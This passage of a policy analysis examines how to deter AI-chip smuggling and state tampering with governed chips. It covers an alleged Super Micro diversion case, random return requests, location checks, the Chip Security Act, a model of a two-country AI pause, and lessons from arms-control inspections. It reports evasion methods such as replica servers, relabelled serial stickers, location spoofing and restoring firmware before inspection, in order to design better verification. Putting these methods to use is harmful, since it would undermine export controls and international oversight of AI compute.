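Confiscating the profit in addition to the fine would help most where margins are high. If every finding led to both, the required probability would fall from 50% to 33% at a margin of 100%, but only from 15% to 13% at a margin of 30%.

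Nobody has measured the detection probability. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers about 10% to 80% plausible. A rough check is to divide the number of chips in public allegations by the total estimated from the grey market, which does not depend on that assumption. This gives 282,000 out of 700,000, or 40%. But 111,000 of the alleged chips belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the evidence about them comes from Bloomberg's reporting rather than an indictment. Leaving them out gives 24%. Given the uncertainty in the grey-market estimate, the true share could be from 7% to 74%.

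Even the 24% depends heavily on the $2.5 billion case, which accounts for 141,000 of the remaining chips. Without it, the share is about 4%, which may be closer to what a smuggler in 2025 could have inferred from public cases. Both figures are shares of chips rather than of smugglers. Large schemes involve more people and paperwork, so the risk to a small dealer is probably lower than the risk to the average chip.

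If the detection probability is 24% and half of all findings lead to the maximum fine, smuggling pays at any margin above 24%. The margins in both of Epoch AI's example deals were higher than that. If every finding led to the maximum fine, smuggling would pay only at margins above 48%, and the less profitable of the two deals would have lost money on average. On these figures, imposing the maximum fine after every finding would deter as much smuggling as doubling the detection probability, and might cost less.

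Smugglers often buy through a shell company, which cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets. If those assets are worth 10% of the deal, even certain detection would not deter the company from a deal with a margin above 10%. Losing access to future supplies would badly hurt an established cloud provider, but it matters little to a company whose owners already planned to abandon it.

Individuals can be sent to prison for up to 20 years for conspiring to violate the export control law. An employee who would earn a $100,000 bonus from a deal, but would give up $5 million to stay out of prison, should refuse if the chance of conviction is above 2%. A regulator can therefore deter many of the employees whose help a smuggler needs, even when it cannot deter the company. A broker who lives beyond the reach of American courts has much less to fear.

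### The dummy servers

The $2.5 billion case shows how much can go wrong with an inspection. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server manufacturer Super Micro Computer: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment.

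According to the indictment, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. In a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way.

To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly set some up for an audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers while surveillance cameras recorded them.

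*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes alleged deception beyond the hardware: false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases, and a "friendly" auditor whom Chang arranged. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

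Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, about three years after the alleged scheme began. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a penalty imposed three years after an offence loses a quarter of its deterrent value.

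If inspectors only compare stickers with a list, a replica with the right sticker will pass no matter how many servers they check. This is worse than no inspection, because the inspectors leave with false evidence that the chips are in place.

A better check would test something that the violator cannot copy. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and confirm the identity of everyone who meets them. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, followed by attestation from a chip that is switched on. A replica would fail attestation because it lacks the secret key needed to sign the answer. Similarly, an inspector of governed chips should not rely on an unbroken seal alone if a violator could buy or print a new one.

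The alleged scheme also makes it harder to treat a firm as a single player. As the defendants' orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds and undermine the audits. If that is right, one part of the company acted as an inspector while two senior people worked against it. The "friendly" auditor resembles the auditors in Gujarat, whom factories could choose and pay until the experiment removed that choice.

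Other people's arrests apparently did little to deter the defendants. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned". Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a press release about further arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and continued as before.

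If the allegation is true, he may have thought his own method was safer than those of the people in the news. But indictments are a biased sample, since they leave out anyone who read the same press release and gave up smuggling. The episode is evidence only that publicity fails to deter some people.

### Asking for the chip back

Instead of travelling to a warehouse, the inspector could ask the owner to send a chip in. Avellar and Grunewald call this a random return request. BIS would keep a register of controlled chips and draw serial numbers from it at random. The owners of those chips would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them by an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would compare each chip with the records and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

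The owner cannot prepare for the request because it does not know which chips it will have to show. An owner that has sent half its chips to China has a 50% chance of failing the first request and an 87.5% chance of failing at least one of three. To pass a request for one of those chips, it would have to find the right chip in a Chinese data centre, remove it and smuggle it back within two days.

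The owner could claim that the missing chip had broken and been thrown away. But failures are rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, so breakage could not plausibly explain several failed requests in a row. A register that required owners to report replacements promptly and hand in the broken chips would remove most of this excuse.

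Avellar and Grunewald also use the replacement rate to argue that return requests would add little to the work data centres already do. That depends on how many chips the inspector requests. Owners of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway. Eleven requests a year, enough for a 10% chance of catching the diversion of 1,000 chips, would add 2% to that work. The 230 needed for a 90% chance would add about 50%, and making 230 requests every month would multiply the work by seven. BIS could lend owners spare chips while theirs are away, which would reduce the lost computing time but not the handling.

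The method has several weaknesses. The register would have to cover chips that change hands abroad, and some foreign governments may not help BIS track them. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A smuggler could also cheat by keeping a small stock of real chips and putting the requested serial number on one of them. Attestation would expose this if someone at the embassy can power up the chip.

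Return requests could also expose physical tampering, because experts could examine the chip without entering the owner's building. They would do little to expose altered firmware, since the owner could restore the original firmware before shipping the chip. They also wouldn't show what the chip had been computing unless the chip kept a record.

### What does each kind of check cost?

The choice between return requests, site visits and remote location checks depends partly on cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, or about $1,000 per working day. The other figures in this example are assumptions.

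Suppose 50 foreign customers each have 2,000 controlled chips, and one has sent half of its chips to China. A return request costs $2,000, of which $500 pays for half a day of staff time and the rest for a technician, a courier and insurance. A site visit costs $20,000, which covers foreign travel and five days of work for two inspectors. A return request for a missing chip always fails, and a visit to the customer that sent chips to China always uncovers the violation.

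| Chance of detection | Return requests | Site visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 requests, $22,000 | 5 visits, $100,000 |
| 50% | 70 requests, $140,000 | 25 visits, $500,000 |
| 90% | 230 requests, $460,000 | 45 visits, $900,000 |

At a 10% detection level, each percentage point of detection costs $2,200 with return requests and $10,000 with visits. At 90%, each point costs about $5,100 with return requests and still $10,000 with visits. The advantage of return requests shrinks because more of the additional requests cover violations that earlier ones would have caught. These figures exclude the cost of the register and of equipping the embassies.

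Visits may still be worth the extra money when the inspector has reason to suspect a particular customer. They can also reveal what a return request cannot, such as unregistered chips or a building with too little electricity for the computers it supposedly houses. A live video tour, in which the inspector tells staff where to point the camera, would be cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could generate a convincing picture of a data centre that does not exist.

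Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for remote location checks would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that a network of trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from CSIS, another US think tank, gives the same estimate and puts the number of servers at 100 to 500. If the network perfectly located the 100,000 chips in the example and no others, it would cost $25,000 to $125,000 per percentage point. If it served a million chips, each group of 100,000 would account for a tenth of that, or $2,500 to $12,500 per point. The network would also work all year, whereas the figures for return requests and visits cover a single round.

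The network's servers would have to allow for normal internet delays, so a chip on an unusually fast private line could appear closer than it is. An attacker who took control of a trusted server could falsify the measurements. Chips in transit or in storage cannot respond. According to CSIS, critics also object that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal does not necessarily mean that a chip is gone.

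This last problem is less serious if the inspector follows up with return requests. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are in China and do not respond to location checks, and 2% of the others also fail to respond for innocent reasons. That leaves about 2,980 unresponsive chips, a third of them smuggled. Requesting ten of these at random costs about $20,000 and gives a 98% chance of finding at least one that the owner cannot produce. Without the location checks, the chance would be less than 10%. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering checks this way, with cheap continuous checks first and visits reserved for high-risk exports and unexplained results. This approach would not catch a smuggler who could make a chip in China appear to respond from Malaysia, so the inspector should still request some chips that appear to be in the right place.

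### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would require some of these checks. It would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" to verify that advanced AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming part of the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the bill and two related ones on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them. As of 5 December, the bill had not become law.

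The industry has disagreed in public about whether the mechanisms are feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the rules (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He added that they never put this in writing. At the end of November, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its chips for government audits.

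The committee's text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises two of the relevant passages. The first permits on-site audits but describes them only as "periodic", so an owner might be able to move chips before each one. The second allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but does not require it. Both criticisms matter for deterrence, and the department could address them without a change in the law by auditing on random dates and choosing to keep the record. A complete record would also serve as the register that return requests need.

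The bill addresses tampering mainly by creating a duty to report. An earlier version, published by the House Select Committee on China, required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to. In the newer committee version, the duty arises when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, including when there is evidence of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. This wording is stricter in one respect, because a chip that stops responding can trigger a report even if nobody has proof of tampering. It also allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which should prevent many false alarms but also gives smugglers some time.

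The bill's mechanisms are meant to reveal a chip's location. An owner who left the location check alone but disabled a log of training runs might not have to report anything under this passage. A law for governed chips would have to cover such safeguards explicitly and penalize disabling them.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and to lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies. The Office does not say that this is because smugglers will give up. If the Act reveals many more diverted chips while penalties remain about as rare as before, the chance of a penalty after detection (q) will fall as the chance of detection (p) rises, and smuggling may stay just as profitable.

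## Can detection deter a state that seeks a decisive lead?

A smuggler who diverts AI chips risks a fine or prison, but no court can impose those penalties on a government that tampers with governed chips to train a secret model. The government may also care little about money or embarrassment if it expects the model to give it a lasting lead over a rival.

The timing of detection also matters more for states than for firms. A court can punish a firm years after the offence, but a rival state can protect itself only if it learns of the violation within the response window. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a prohibited training run after the violator has finished and copied the model provides information but not a warning.

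The deterrence threshold for p, the chance of detection, is still G/(G + L). But G is now a strategic advantage, L is the loss that other states choose to impose in response, and p counts only detection that comes while they can still respond.

### A pause between two rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to a 36-month pause in making their most advanced AI more capable, while both continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. Either country could break the agreement by secretly making its AI more capable. The table gives a country's payoff for each combination of choices.

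| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both countries pause, each gets 2.5. If only one advances, it achieves a breakout worth 3.2, and the country that waits gets 0.6. If both advance, they are in a contested race worth 1.0 to each.

Gan derives these payoffs by assuming that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless one side breaks out. A catastrophe would reduce both values to zero. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

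Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore race and receive a payoff of 1.0, although each would receive 2.5 if both held back.

With monitoring, findings of a secret advance arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. Let w be the length of the response window in months. The chance that no finding arrives in that time is e^(−mw), so the detection probability is

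p = 1 − e^(−mw).

If a finding arrives in time, the other country resumes development, and both are back in the contested race. Compared with complying, a violator therefore gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if the finding comes in time. The deterrence threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Setting p equal to this and solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

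m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than the follower's six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as the gap closes. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average but has a 32% chance of arriving within 12.

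A follower that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring.

### What the two sides will pay

Monitoring costs each country 27m, which it pays before the pause begins. A country will accept this only if cooperation is still worth more than the race, so it will pay at most 1.5. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

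Monitoring at this maximum rate has a 49% chance of detecting a breakout in a 12-month window. The two countries can therefore afford enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but neither would pay for enough to detect one more than half the time.

The agreement also gets harder to sustain as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower then has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

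| Months into the pause | Window for a follower's breakout | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails once its payoff drops below the 1.0 each country could get by racing. This happens when the window is 6.9 months, because deterrence then requires the most monitoring either side will buy. The window reaches that length 18.9 months into the pause.

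If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. After that, the planned end of the pause comes before a follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin, because the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12.

Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader needs longer to restart its programme after a finding. It ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. An agreement can last longer if it makes cooperation safer. If the follower has to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation ends at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

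These dates are not forecasts. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and small changes to them can have large effects. If a breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the deterrence threshold would rise to 50%. The countries would then need slightly more monitoring than they would pay for, even on the first day.

The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months, and was overtaken, would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If being first to build such AI is all that matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by breaking out.

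### From secret development to tampering

Gan's model covers secret AI development by any means, but it does not include seals or chips with safeguards. We would have to change several of its parts to apply it to tampering.

Inspections would have to produce the rate of findings, m. Suppose a state has tampered with 1% of its registered chips, and a check always recognises a tampered one. Four random checks a month would give a 3.9% chance of detection each month, more than the 3.1% that deterrence requires at the start of Gan's pause. By month 18, the window would be shorter, so deterrence would require six checks a month. Checks on registered chips are therefore unlikely to make monitoring impractical. The main difficulties would be finding hidden chips, which random sampling cannot reach, and the secrets that inspectors might learn.

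The length of the window would depend on how many chips the state altered. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research. A state that altered four times as many chips would face about four times the risk of detection each month, but would still need more than half as much time to catch up as it would with fewer chips. Its overall risk of detection would rise, so it would have reason to alter fewer chips and take longer, if the pause lasted long enough.

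The most important change from Gan's model is that a state caught tampering could offer to repair the chips and comply. In the model, a country that has started a secret programme cannot stop it, so its rival can only race or wait. Given such an offer, the rival would be choosing between a race worth 1.0 and renewed cooperation worth 2.5, and would probably forgive the violation. If the violator expects forgiveness, it has little to lose by tampering.

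An agreement on chips would therefore need smaller penalties that the injured state would want to impose. For example, the agreement might let that state run some of its own paused chips for as long as the violator had used the tampered ones. The violator would then lose its head start, and the agreement would stay in force.

We would also have to drop Gan's assumption that every finding is true and public. A broken seal can have an innocent cause, and ruling that out would use up part of the response window.

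An agreement about chips could help the inspectors by limiting the growth in research capacity that shrinks Gan's window. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could halt the production of advanced AI chips if they had to, because one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines and another, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the window would shrink much more slowly, although better algorithms could still shorten it.

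### Who would punish a state?

The IAEA warned in its 1983 booklet that detection alone might not deter a state, and the agency has little power to punish one. It cannot physically stop a violation or force a state to obey. Its board can demand that the state correct the problem, and it can report the problem to the UN Security Council. The board can also cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. In the booklet, the agency expected a formal finding to cause at least some public humiliation.

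It also noted that collective sanctions had not been very effective against Italy in 1936 or Southern Rhodesia in 1968. The reactions of individual states would matter more, and these would vary with the violator's geopolitical position and its dependence on foreign supplies. An embargo on AI chips would do a lot of harm to a country that imported all of them but would have little effect on one that made its own.

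In Gan's model, the injured country responds to a breakout by restarting its own programme, because it values the contested race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. This response does not depend on a court or a vote, so the threat is credible as long as the violator believes that its rival will act in its own interest.

That belief has to be fairly strong. If the follower thinks the leader would restart in time after a finding with probability q, then q times the detection probability must be at least 32%. The two countries will pay for a detection probability of at most 49%, so q must be at least 65% even at the start of the pause. It could be lower than that if the leader's government might spend months arguing over the evidence.

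The threat also becomes less credible if the race is very dangerous. The payoffs in the table assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race, but Gan assumes 80% in the scenario used for the rest of the paper. At that risk, a leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

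A much safer race causes the opposite problem. If racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less to both countries. They will pay for so little monitoring that the agreement fails almost immediately. The threat to restart the race can therefore enforce an agreement only if both countries fear the race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that neither would restart it.

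Penalties that do not increase the danger would avoid this problem. A rival could withhold chips, machine parts or access to its markets. It could also be given a limited, temporary right to use more computing power, which would be less risky than a full race. These measures would also be easier to carry out than a threat to abandon the whole agreement.

### When the rivals are equals

If neither country is ahead, a secret advance immediately gives the violator a lead. If any lead is decisive, the other country has no time to respond, and in Gan's model no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

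However, a small lead may not be worth much. Gan also considers equal rivals for whom a breakout succeeds only once it gains a lead of a certain size. The table gives this lead as the time a country would need to gain it at full speed, starting from the first day of the pause.

| Lead needed | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never begins |
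| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | Month 22.8 |

Rivals can also differ in capability but have similar computing power. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. The countries would not agree to that much monitoring at the standard cost, but they would at half the cost.

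Cooperation also depends on how the rivals expect a race to go. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a contested race, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and cooperation in the main example ends at month 2.9. Daley notes that a leader that expects its advantage to last may not want an agreement, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more hopeful argument for equal rivals. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if monitoring is perfect, immediate and harmless to the state that accepts it, even if one side can arm quickly and the other responds slowly. With such monitoring, if one side cheats, the other learns of it at once and responds as quickly as it would have without an agreement. It is therefore no worse off for having signed, and both sides save the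 cost of an arms race for as long as the agreement holds.

This conclusion differs from Gan's because Gan assumes that findings take time to arrive. It suggests that equal rivals need continuous monitoring more than occasional visits. But continuous monitoring reveals a lot about the state that accepts it, and Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason such deals are rare.

### Inspections that reveal too much

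An inspector who enters a military site to look for banned weapons may learn how to attack it. According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more openness than this limit allows, no level of inspection will work.

Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but omits the danger that it will reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman model that danger and omit the resources. They suspect that paying for inspectors rarely prevents a deal, since the expense is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming. If they are right, a realistic version of Gan's monitoring cost would consist mostly of lost secrets. A monitoring method that revealed less could then extend an agreement considerably, while hiring cheaper inspectors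 would do little.

The historical cases support this view. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting Soviet and American inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits at its own sites.

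The two countries found a solution in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each allowed permanent inspectors at one missile factory. American negotiators also proposed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that some violations might escape notice, but they thought the inspections were useful and did not reveal enough to be dangerous.

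Tamper checks on AI chips have a similar advantage, because an inspector who examines the seals on a few randomly chosen chips learns much less than one who reads the logs of every training run. The register of chips is a bigger problem, because a list of every data centre's location and size would help an enemy choose targets. A state could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, then reveal only the entries selected at random. The state could not change the list after the draw, and the inspector would never see the other entries. The hashes would not prove that the list was complete.

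Daley warns that even summaries of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computing power is. A rival could combine this data with satellite pictures and hiring data, or keep it until it had better AI to analyse it. Better analysis makes violations easier to detect, but it also gives the inspected state more reason to withhold data. Daley thinks engineers may be able to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, but notes that nobody has shown this to work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

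Negotiators may also disagree about how much inspection is enough in ways that no formula can settle. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

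### The buildings that inspectors never saw

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. In 1983, the agency wrote that Iraq was meeting its obligations and that the inspections planned for the centre's main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any diversion.

Iraq did most of its secret development work in an area of Tuwaitha that safeguards inspectors had never entered, according to Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the 1991 Gulf War and whose remarks the Washington Institute reports. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts the declared facilities at little more than a quarter of the site. An account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, says that escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high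 hid what lay behind them.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme went undetected for a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium and several secret methods of enriching it. Baute, the director of the IAEA's Iraq office, blames an inspection system that mainly verified what states chose to declare (*Timeline IRAQ*, 2004).

The chance of detection in the declared buildings may well have been high, but it barely affected the programme's chance of success. The inspections may have encouraged Iraq to hide its work elsewhere, where the risk of detection was too low to deter it. Inspections did not fully protect the declared material either. Iraq later disclosed that it had tried to recover highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel.

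For governed chips, the equivalent mistake would be to check the seals in one hall of a data centre without checking the rest of the site. Inspectors should at least search every building on a declared site for unregistered chips. Similar access to Tuwaitha would have exposed much of the activity there, though not the equipment Iraq kept elsewhere.

The inspections after the war were far more intrusive. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and governments supplied them with intelligence. Even so, the enrichment equipment disappeared when Iraq kept one team out of a military camp for three days. Inspectors found it only when they arrived without notice at another camp, where two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Others chased the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

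Baute believes that these inspections deterred any large prohibited programme, but admits that deterrence is difficult to measure. Iraq was also under sanctions, and inspectors had destroyed the equipment it would have needed. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them when sanctions ended. This is consistent with deterrence, but does not show how much of it came from inspections.

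The inspections did not reassure the United States. Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. Iraq had reason to distrust the inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help overthrow the government. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting its leader, and that without this conflict between transparency and security the two countries could have avoided the war of 2003.

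Iraq therefore suffered enormously for a violation it was no longer committing. If a state expects punishment whether or not it complies, detection gives it little reason to comply. The case is also a limited guide to agreements between rivals, because Iraq accepted intrusive inspections after losing a war, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such terms voluntarily.

### What past treaties allowed inspectors to do

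Rivals who negotiate as equals have usually agreed to narrower arrangements. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and 5% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution. In treaties with more members, 47% of the mechanisms used such inspectors.

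An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore probably start with each country inspecting the other. Inspectors are also most likely to be spies under that arrangement. An international inspectorate could reduce the danger by telling each side only whether the other had complied, but the CIA's success in Iraq gives states a reason to doubt that such a body could keep their secrets.

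International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals at declared facilities, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing power and on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This could detect tampering at registered data centres much sooner than occasional visits. But cameras in the declared halls at Tuwaitha would have been no more useful than inspectors there, so the proposal also relies on electricity and chip export data that could reveal undeclared sites.

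The Uppsala data describe what treaties permitted, not how often inspectors caught violations or deterred them. Frequent use of remote monitoring is therefore weak evidence that it works. States may have accepted it at declared sites because it threatened few of their secrets.

Many treaties let one state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects cheating, which could in principle include undeclared buildings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that, in practice, states have not used this right when the violator was backed by a great power. In an agreement about AI chips, the suspected violator might itself be a great power. The researchers therefore suggest letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. For an undeclared data centre, the trigger would have to be visible from outside, such as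 an unexplained rise in electricity use, and the host state would still have to let inspectors in.
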